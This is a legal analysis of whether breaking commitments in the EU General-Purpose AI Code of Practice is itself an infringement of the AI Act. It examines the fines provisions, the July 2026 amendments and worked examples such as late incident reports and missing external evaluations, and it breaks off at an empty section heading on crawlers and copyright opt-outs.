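# Legal consequences of breaching commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

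## What is the Code of Practice, and what does signing it commit a company to?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from industry and other interested groups, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. The Act binds every company within its scope, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code contains 12 commitments for signatories, each with more detailed steps called measures.

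General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or offers it free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers that offer models in the EU have the same duties wherever they are based. The AI Office, which supervises them, is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office count as references to the Commission.

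EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation replaced one paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice, but did not change Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties described below.

### What the Act requires of signatories and non-signatories alike

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

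- (a) keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- (b) give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act
- (c) put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data
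- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Points (a) and (b) do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the provider also publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, though points (c) and (d) still apply. This exception does not cover models that present systemic risk. The Act uses that term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

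Under Article 51, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to classify a model as having systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four further duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

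These duties are brief and general, so a provider has to work out what "adequate" means for its own model and then satisfy the Commission that it is right. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) therefore allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

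The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for this purpose. This confirmation does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, which under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) comes only from compliance with harmonised standards.

### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter has one commitment, which signatories can use to prove that they comply with Article 53(1)(a) and (b). They promise to document each model before it reaches the EU market, using a standard Model Documentation Form that covers details including architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years and normally answer requests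 from downstream companies within 14 days.

The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, which serves to prove that the provider has the copyright policy Article 53(1)(c) requires. Signatories promise that their web crawlers will not get around paywalls and will obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want crawled. They also promise to put safeguards in place against outputs that infringe copyright and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints. Following the chapter does not establish that a provider has complied with copyright law itself, which is for national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU to decide.

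The Safety and Security chapter holds the other ten commitments. It concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and it serves to prove compliance with Article 55. The wording of each commitment is in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. In outline:

- Commitment 1 is to adopt, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide plan for managing systemic risk.
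- Commitments 2 to 4 are to identify systemic risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead with a model.
- Commitments 5 and 6 are to put safety and cybersecurity protections in place.
- Commitment 7 is to send the AI Office a report on each model and its risks, and to complete that report before the model goes on the market.
- Commitment 8 is to allocate responsibility for systemic risk inside the company.
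- Commitments 9 and 10 are to report serious incidents and to keep records, publishing summaries where necessary.

The commitments vary in precision. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, and must report some incidents involving critical infrastructure within two days. Anyone with the dates can check whether it met these deadlines. Commitment 8, by contrast, includes a promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that commitment. It uses the methods lawyers apply to statutes, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the commitment's purpose. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a provider to allocate four roles (risk oversight, risk ownership,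 support and monitoring, and assurance), because that measure most needs clarification. A dispute over whether a signatory had breached a commitment of this kind would probably start with what it had promised.

The table below matches the Act's duties to the Code. It matches the Article 55 duties by subject because the commitments in the corresponding chapter of the Code do not cite individual points of the article.

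| Duty in the AI Act | Commitments in the Code |
|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) and (b): documentation | Transparency, Commitment 1 |
| Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Copyright, Commitment 1 |
| Article 53(1)(d): public training summary | None |
| Article 55(1)(a): model evaluation | Safety and Security, mainly Commitment 3 |
| Article 55(1)(b): assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Safety and Security, Commitments 1 to 5 |
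| Article 55(1)(c): serious incidents | Safety and Security, Commitment 9 |
| Article 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | Safety and Security, Commitment 6 |

The table omits Commitments 7, 8 and 10 of the Safety and Security chapter because Article 55(1) has no separate matching duties. These commitments support the other duties by requiring the provider to document its work and name the people responsible for it.

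### The public training summary

The table's row for point (d) is empty because the commitments in the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover only points (a), (b) and (c) of Article 53. This gap is easy to overlook because the Commission describes the two chapters as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 53 in general. Point (d) of the Act requires a public summary of training content, which has its own template. The template dates from 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code, according to the Portuguese government's page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*.

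Under Article 56(2), which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 56*, the AI Office and the Board are to aim for codes that also cover the level of detail in the training summary, but the template ended up setting this instead. A company that has signed all three chapters must therefore still publish the summary, and cannot cite the Code as proof that it has done so. A missing summary, as with OpenAI's GPT-5, may infringe the Act but does not breach a Code commitment.

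### How a company signs

A provider signs by filling in a Signatory Form and emailing it to the AI Office. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. The Commission uses softer language in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), where it says that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". The legal status of the commitments depends on the Act, not on either phrase.

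Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter and must prove compliance with them in some other way. Providers whose models present no systemic risk can sign only the two chapters on Article 53. They may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission then expects them to specify which models they will apply it to.

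The Code has no signing deadline, although the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version, which suggests that an existing signature does not carry over to it. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

### What the Commission offers in return

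The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. It also says it will focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they follow the Code. It said the AI Office would assume good faith from companies that had only just signed and would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment, for example if they needed time to put the cybersecurity measures in place.

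Companies that don't sign the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. In practice, this makes the Code a benchmark for non-signatories too. They may also receive more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how these companies work.

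Signatories also have their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. It works towards consistent application of the Code.

The right to rely on the Code comes from the Act. The other benefits of signing come from enforcement policy, and none of them amounts to immunity. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission's Guidelines of 18 July 2025, which explain who has to comply and when, are not legally binding. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The promise to focus enforcement on adherence to the Code also has a disadvantage for signatories, since a departure from the Code is likely to be among the first things the AI Office notices.

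### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The other eleven are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

The list used to be longer. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, and an earlier version of the European Commission's page had 28 full signatories. Eight of those 28 are no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one company has joined. None of the eight is a leading model developer. It is unclear from the list alone whether they withdrew or the Commission removed them.

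xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That is the longest and most demanding of the three, but it leaves xAI to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through alternative adequate means.

Meta refused to sign the Code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) dates the announcement to 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories, though that does not mean they publicly refused. Some of the companies that signed also had doubts. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said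 it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

Meta signed a different EU code in July 2026, as PPC Land reported. That code covers labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act, and signing it has no bearing on Articles 53 and 55.

### Three dates

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers must comply with them for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market from that date.

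The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers, such as requiring information or access to a model, started a year later, on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). An earlier breach could fall in the period when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, a signatory may have a newer model to which the duties apply in full and an older one still in its transition period.

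## Is breaking a Code commitment itself an infringement of the AI Act?

Breaking a Code commitment is not itself an infringement of the AI Act, because the Act does not require providers to keep the commitments they make in the Code. The Commission can still fine a provider if the same conduct also breaches Article 53 or 55, but it has to find that breach of the Act and cannot rely on the breach of the Code alone. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on the point, so the answer depends on the wording of the Act, especially Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

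### The four grounds for a fine

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider for any of the following, whether intentional or negligent:

- (a) infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation"
- (b) not answering an Article 91 request for documents or information, or giving information that is wrong, incomplete or misleading
- (c) not carrying out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93
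- (d) not giving the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate under Article 92.

None of the four points mentions codes of practice. "This Regulation" in point (a) means the AI Act. The Code is a separate document written by independent experts. Article 56 provides for codes of practice but does not make their contents part of the Act.

Points (c) and (d) depend on a request from the Commission. If an evaluation had raised serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission could request something that a company had already promised under the Code, such as a particular safeguard. A company that refused would risk a fine for the refusal, whether or not it had signed the Code.

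Point (b) is less clear, because its second half does not mention a request. Signatories send the AI Office documents that the Act does not expressly require, including their Frameworks and Model Reports. Article 99(5), a similar rule on information for national authorities, covers only information supplied "in reply to a request". Article 101 lacks those words, so the Commission could argue that point (b) covers misleading information in a Framework or Model Report even if it never requested the document under Article 91.

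However, Article 91(4), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires each request to mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. This suggests that the fine is meant only for replies to requests, and that narrower reading seems more likely, although the text does not settle it. On either reading, the fine would be for the misleading information, not for breaking the commitment.

The July 2026 amendments are a useful comparison. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office supervises certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding by decision under the new Article 75b. Article 75c covers companies that fail to comply with "the relevant provisions of this Regulation or with commitments made binding", and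 lists breach of a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine.

The 2026 wording about AI systems refers to relevant provisions in the same words as Article 101(1)(a), but adds commitments made binding by a decision. If "relevant provisions" already covered commitments, the legislators would not have needed that addition. The case for covering Code commitments is weaker still, because no decision makes them binding and Article 101 does not list them. The 2026 wording is only a guide to what the 2024 wording about models means, but here it supports the same reading as the ordinary meaning.

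### What relying on the Code means

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance with duties that exist with or without it.

If breaching the Code were itself an infringement of the AI Act, signatories would have stricter legal duties than other providers, and the Act contains no rule to that effect. For example, suppose two providers both keep good technical documentation and take 20 days to answer a routine question from a company building on their model. Only one has signed the Transparency chapter, which normally requires an answer within 14 days. Only that provider would have infringed the Act, although Article 53(1)(b) applies equally to both and sets no deadline.

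The Code's objectives, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, fit this reading. They describe the Code as "a guiding document for demonstrating compliance" and caution that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* repeats that caution for companies considering signing.

This clause means that the Commission can still find an infringement by a company that keeps the Code. It does not directly address companies that break the Code, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. On this clause alone, the Code could have been a minimum standard, so that keeping it was not always enough but breaking it was always an infringement. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) rule this out because they let providers use alternative adequate means, so a provider can lawfully comply without following the Code at all.

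The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the same approach in paragraphs 94 to 98:

- Paragraph 94 describes adherence as a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" and confirms that other ways are open.
- Paragraph 95 explains what the Commission expects from providers that use those other ways.
- Paragraph 96 says the Commission may treat commitments that a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.
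- Paragraph 97 allows providers whose models present no systemic risk to take on the commitments about systemic risk, even though Article 55 does not apply to them.
- Paragraph 98 says that implemented commitments became relevant to assessing compliance only on 2 August 2025, when the duties in the Act began to apply.

Paragraph 98 is the most telling evidence that signing the Code does not itself create a duty under the Act. The Commission asked companies to sign before 1 August 2025, but treated the commitments as having no bearing on compliance until there were duties to comply with. If signing had created a duty, it would have applied from the date of signature.

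A broken commitment might lead to an infringement of Article 53(4) or 55(2) itself in one way. Under the European Commission's text of Article 53, providers that "do not adhere to an approved code of practice" and do not follow a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". This would seem to cover a signatory that has stopped following the relevant part of the Code, as well as a company that never signed. The signatory would then have to show that it meets the duty in some other way.

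If a signatory broke a commitment and could not show an equally good alternative, the Commission might argue that it had infringed the requirement to demonstrate compliance, in addition to any breach of the underlying duty. It is unclear whether this requirement is a separate duit that can lead to a fine or only a description of how to prove compliance. The Act also doesn't specify how much of the Code a company must miss before it no longer "adheres". The Guidelines say that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect", which suggests that a single lapse would affect only the duty it concerns. Even on the Commission's best argument, the infringement would be the failure to demonstrate compliance rather than the broken commitment itself, so a signatory that could show an equally good alternative would not have infringed the Act.

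### The case for treating a breach as an infringement

The best textual argument for the opposite view comes from Article 89(1), which allows the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". Read literally, this makes adherence part of compliance, so breaking a Code commitment would itself infringe the Act.

That reading of Article 89(1) goes too far, because it would put Meta in breach simply for following its own methods of compliance, which Article 53(4) allows. One could limit the argument to signatories, but Article 89(1) would then impose an extra duty on them, which would be strange for a provision that only gives the AI Office a power to monitor.

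It makes more sense to read adherence to the Code as one of the things the AI Office may look at when it checks compliance, as the European Commission does in paragraph 105 of the Guidelines. Article 89(2) also supports this reading. It allows companies that build on a model to complain about "an infringement of this Regulation" and requires them to identify the provisions of the Act concerned, but they have no equivalent right to complain that a provider has broken the Code.

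Article 56(5) gives less support. Under the amended text in *Article 56*, the AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that participants report regularly on how they are implementing their commitments. This requires the AI Office to try to obtain reports, but it does not require any company to provide them. Where the legislators wanted to impose a duty on providers, they did so directly, as in Article 91(5), under which a provider "shall supply the information requested". Under paragraph 102 of the Guidelines, the AI Office also expects proactive reporting from providers of systemic-risk models who rely on alternative means, so an expectation of reports does not show that signatories have a special legal status.

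The Commission's enforcement policy gives more practical than legal support to the view that breaking a Code commitment is itself an infringement. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so a signatory will reasonably treat the Code as the rule. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) seems to reflect a similar view when it describes the Code as an effort to turn safety principles into "enforceable measures". That description is fair if it means that the AI Office can check a company's conduct against specific steps, but the Commission cannot fine a company merely for missing one.

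A policy about where to look first cannot add a fifth ground for fines to Article 101. The European Commission's wording also distinguishes commitments under the Code from obligations under the Act. Its questions and answers on signing the Code refer to signatories that have "broken their commitments under the code", and use "obligations" for what providers owe under the Act. Paragraph 115 of the Guidelines says that the Commission will use fines from 2 August 2026 to enforce "compliance with all obligations", and does not mention fines for broken commitments.

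The last argument comes from Article 101, which requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice, along with binding commitments under Article 93(3), when it sets a fine. Since Code commitments affect the size of the fine and are listed next to binding ones, they might seem to be legal obligations too.

But this sentence is about "fixing the amount of the fine", which the Commission does only after it has established one of the four grounds. The article also lists the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement separately from the commitments. If breaking a commitment were itself the infringement, those factors would already cover its seriousness. The more natural reading is that the commitments affect the size of a fine once the Commission has another reason to impose one.

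### Penalties need a clear legal basis

If these provisions are unclear, they should not be read as creating a new ground for fines. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits convicting anyone for conduct that was not an offence in law at the time. The article refers to criminal offences, but the EU courts have also applied the underlying principle to administrative fines, for example in competition law. In *Könecke* (1984), a case about agricultural aid, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

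Article 101(1)(a) gives companies notice that they may be fined for infringing the Act, but not that they may be fined for breaking commitments in a separate, voluntary document. Some of those commitments are open-ended, such as promoting "a healthy risk culture". If breaching the Code were itself an infringement, changes to the Code could also create new grounds for fines without a vote in the European Parliament or the Council.

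The Commission can impose only the fines that EU law allows, and a company's signature cannot add to them. Supporters of the opposite view could reply that signatories knew what they were promising and that someone with authority to bind the company signed the form. That would make it hard for a signatory to claim it was unaware of the commitments, but it would not give the Commission the power to fine the company for breaching them.

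The principle does not prevent legislators from using general terms, so a company could not escape a fine under Article 55 just because "adequate" cybersecurity is open to interpretation. The Commission could use the Code to help explain what "adequate" means, as long as it was enforcing the duty in Article 55.

### General validity: a power the Commission no longer has

Until July 2026, the Code could have become more than voluntary in one way. The second part of Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to give an approved code "general validity" across the EU by adopting an implementing act, which is a binding measure adopted under the supervision of a committee of member state representatives.

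The Act did not define "general validity". General validity presumably would have extended the Code's effect to companies that had not signed. The Code might have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but even then Articles 53 and 55 would have remained the source of the duties. An implementing act cannot amend or supplement the law it implements, so the Commission could not have used one to add duties.

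The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Article 1(21) of the Digital Omnibus replaced Article 56(6), and the new version requires the Commission only to assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitor how well they achieve their objectives, and publish its assessment of their adequacy. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council explained that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law's articles. This one is the legislators' clearest statement on the Code's status, and it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that every breach of the Code is an infringement of the Act.

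The Commission does not appear to have used the power while it had it, although it did take the separate step of publishing an assessment that the Code was adequate. The amendments removing the power took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began six days later, so it never had both powers at once.

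Paragraph 99 of the Guidelines and the original recital 117, which DATUREX's *Recital 117* reproduces, still describe general validity as an option. However, the legislators have since deleted that power from the article, and neither text can preserve it.

Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 89(1) still refer to an "approved" code, but the deleted provision was the only one that used the word "approve" for a code of practice under Article 56. A company might argue that there is no approved code, so nobody can rely on the Code and the AI Office has no power to monitor adherence to it. Recital 41 counters this argument by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but the second reference must be a mistake for Article 55(2), because Article 54(2) concerns the EU representatives of foreign companies.

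Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. According to the Guidelines, these rules would apply to all providers. Breaking such a rule would be much closer to an infringement than breaking the Code, because the rule would be a binding requirement on how to carry out a duty in the Act.

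The Commission cannot adopt common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9) while the Code counts as adequate. It has to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, so its assessment could change, but it is less clear whether a later change would be enough to trigger that power. Companies would have to follow any common rules because of the implementing act, not because they had signed the Code.

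### How lawyers have described the Code's status

The legal scholar Martin Ebers gave the Code more legal weight than the amended Act allows. He argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), which discussed the third draft, that the Code would take effect only once the Commission had adopted it by implementing act. In his view, compliance would then create a presumption of conformity, as it does with a harmonised standard, and the Court of Justice would treat the Code as "part of EU law".

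The legislators have since rejected the presumption and removed the implementing act. A weaker version of the claim that the Code is part of EU law could hold, because the Commission's adequacy assessment still gives the Code a role in applying the Act. Even then, breaching the Code would not in itself infringe the Act. Ebers compared the Code to harmonised standards, which the Court already regards as part of EU law but which companies remain free in principle not to follow.

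Ebers also objected that the draft Code contained requirements with no basis in the Act, which supports the view that the two are separate. His examples included external assessments of systemic risk before a model's release, and steps to stop other companies' AI systems from repeatedly producing content that infringes copyright. The final Copyright chapter still commits signatories to safeguards against infringing outputs. If Ebers is right that neither the Act nor the EU's copyright directive requires these safeguards, a signatory without them breaks the Code but does not infringe Article 53.

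Practitioners have paid more attention to how the Code affects the way companies prove compliance. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the final text as "far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" than a voluntary framework. This is a plausible prediction of how the AI Office will work, since even companies that have not signed may have to compare their measures with the Code. But a baseline for proof is not a legal duty. It affects how much a company has to explain, and a good explanation can be enough to show compliance.

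### Breaking one without the other

The Code and the Act are separate, so a company can breach either one without breaching the other. The examples in the table assume that the company has signed the relevant chapter of the Code and that the Act's duties already apply to the model in full.

| What the company does | Under the Code | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its Framework to the AI Office a week late | Breach of Safety and Security Commitment 1 | No infringement from the delay alone, as Article 55 sets no such deadline |
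| Has no systemic-risk model, signs the Safety and Security chapter, then ignores it | Breach for the models it specified | No infringement of Article 55, which does not apply |
| Publishes no summary of its training content | No breach | Infringement of Article 53(1)(d) |
| Gives weak cybersecurity to a systemic-risk model that is less capable than a freely downloadable one | No breach, because Commitment 6 exempts the model | Possible infringement of Article 55(1)(d) |
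| Never reports a serious incident involving its systemic-risk model | Breach of Safety and Security Commitment 9 | Infringement of Article 55(1)(c) |

A company could follow the Code's cybersecurity commitment and still infringe the AI Act. Commitment 6 exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption. It requires adequate cybersecurity protection for every general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure.

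The company could argue that very little protection is adequate for a model that adds nothing to what is already public. The Commission might well accept this, because it assessed the Code as adequate with the exemption included. But it would not have to, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An attack on the infrastructure could also cause harm unrelated to the value of the stolen model.

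The case of the late Framework becomes more complicated if the company does not cooperate. If the AI Office noticed the delay and the Commission requested the document under Article 91, the company's refusal to provide it would fall under Article 101(1)(b). The delay might also lead the AI Office to ask whether the company had a working Framework. Without one, the company would have trouble showing that it had assessed and mitigated systemic risks, as Article 55(1)(b) requires.

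Many disputes would probably fall between these examples, where the Code sets a precise figure and the Act sets a general standard. For instance, the Code requires signatories to report some incidents involving critical infrastructure within two days, while Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires reports "without undue delay". A report on the third day breaks the commitment, but whether it also infringes the Act depends on what the company knew, what it did in the meantime and whether it had a good reason to wait.

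## How does a broken commitment count as evidence of an infringement?

A broken commitment can help the Commission prove an infringement of the AI Act, but its value as evidence depends on how closely the commitment follows a duty in the Act. Article 55(1)(c) already requires signatories to report serious incidents, so the Commission hardly needs the Code when a signatory never reports one. The Commission may have no case when a signatory does not publish a summary of its safety plans, because that commitment follows the Act less closely.

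Since breaking the Code is not in itself an infringement, the Commission has to link the broken commitment to a duty in Article 53 or 55 and show that the company did not meet that duty. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Breaking the commitment deprives the company of its simplest way to demonstrate compliance, but it may still have met the duty.

### Three kinds of commitment

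Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, did not sort the commitments by how closely they follow the Act, and the Act does not do so either. Comparing the two texts suggests three kinds:

- Some commitments restate a duty in the Act. Under Commitment 9, signatories report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", the same words as in Article 55(1)(c). Breaking such a commitment is normally an infringement as well, because the same facts prove both.
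- Some add detail to a general duty. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity, and the Code lists specific protections such as multi-factor authentication. A missing protection is evidence that the company's security was inadequate, but the company can answer it.
- Some go beyond the Act. For example, signatories promise not to block outside evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. Article 55 has no similar rule, so a breach proves no infringement, although it may prompt the AI Office to look for one.

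A single commitment can contain more than one kind of promise. Commitment 9, for example, restates the duty to report incidents and adds time limits in days, so the Commission would have to consider which promise the company broke.

Companies and the Commission may also disagree about whether a commitment reflects a duty under the Act or adds to it. A signatory accused of an infringement could argue, as Meta has, that the Code goes further than the Act.

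### A serious incident reported late

Measure 9.3 gives a signatory a set number of days to submit its initial report, depending on the harm. The count starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
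| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit the final report within 60 days of the resolution.

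If a signatory learns that its model contributed to a death and reports this 40 days later, it has broken its commitment unless the exception for "exceptional circumstances" applies. Article 55(1)(c) sets no number of days, so the Commission would have to explain why 40 days was an undue delay.

The Code would help it do so. Independent experts considered ten days long enough, and the company agreed. The initial report needs only basic information, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, to the best of the company's knowledge. The company can note what it does not yet know and analyze root causes later. An unfinished investigation would therefore be a poor excuse. So would fear of admitting fault, because under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

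The same arguments would carry little weight against a report on day 11.

Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets similar limits of two, ten and 15 days for reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Commission could argue that the legislators considered these limits reasonable. The company could reply that the legislators left them out of Article 55, presumably on purpose. Both points are fair, but if a report was very late, the comparison would probably help the Commission more than the company.

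The five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches faces a different objection, which is that the Act may not require providers to report them. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems and harms such as death or disruption of critical infrastructure. In paragraph 103 of the Guidelines, the European Commission took the view that providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Court of Justice disagreed, a company could miss the five-day limit without infringing Article 55(1)(c). The cybersecurity breach itself might still be evidence of inadequate cybersecurity under Article 55(1)(d).

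### A Model Report that is late or lacks an external evaluation

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The signatory must send any update to the Model Report within five business days of confirming it.

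Article 55 does not mention a Model Report, and Article 56(5), which the Code also cites as a basis for Commitment 7, does not require companies to report.

Suppose a signatory sends the full report 30 business days after release. If the report was ready on the day of release and someone forgot to send it, the signatory has broken its commitment but probably has not infringed the Act. The Commission would have a much stronger case of infringement if the report was late because the signatory had not finished testing the model.

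Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from placing a model on the market, and recital 114 says they should evaluate the model, particularly before that point. A late report would alert the AI Office to a possible breach of this duty, but the Commission would still have to prove the breach from test results, dates and internal decisions.

A Model Report can also arrive on time but without an independent external evaluation. Appendix 3.5 requires one for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The second applies if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.4 requires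 the company to justify in the report why it used either exception.

A signatory that tests its model only internally and meets neither exception breaks its commitment, but Article 55(1)(a) does not specify who must evaluate the model. It requires state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing. Thorough internal testing could therefore be enough under the Act.

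The missing external evaluation would matter more if the company's internal tests were also weak, or if its testers had no expertise in the risk concerned, such as biological weapons. Under paragraph 114 of the Guidelines, the Commission also plans to consider that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first, so the omission is unlikely to lead to an early fine.

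### A summary that the company does not publish

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

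Article 55 does not require providers to publish anything, and Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish only a summary of training content. A signatory that publishes nothing about its Framework therefore does not infringe any duty to publish under the Act. It may not have broken its commitment either, because it can argue that publication was not necessary.

The condition can also count against the signatory, because if publication was necessary to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the signatory failed to mitigate that risk under Article 55(1)(b). Suppose a signatory knows that a common way of connecting its model to other software disables an important safeguard, and that the companies using the model need to know this. Not telling them could infringe the Act. But if it warned them privately, it would have dealt with the risk without publishing a summary. The Commission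 would therefore have to show that the risk remained.

### A crawler that ignores an opt-out

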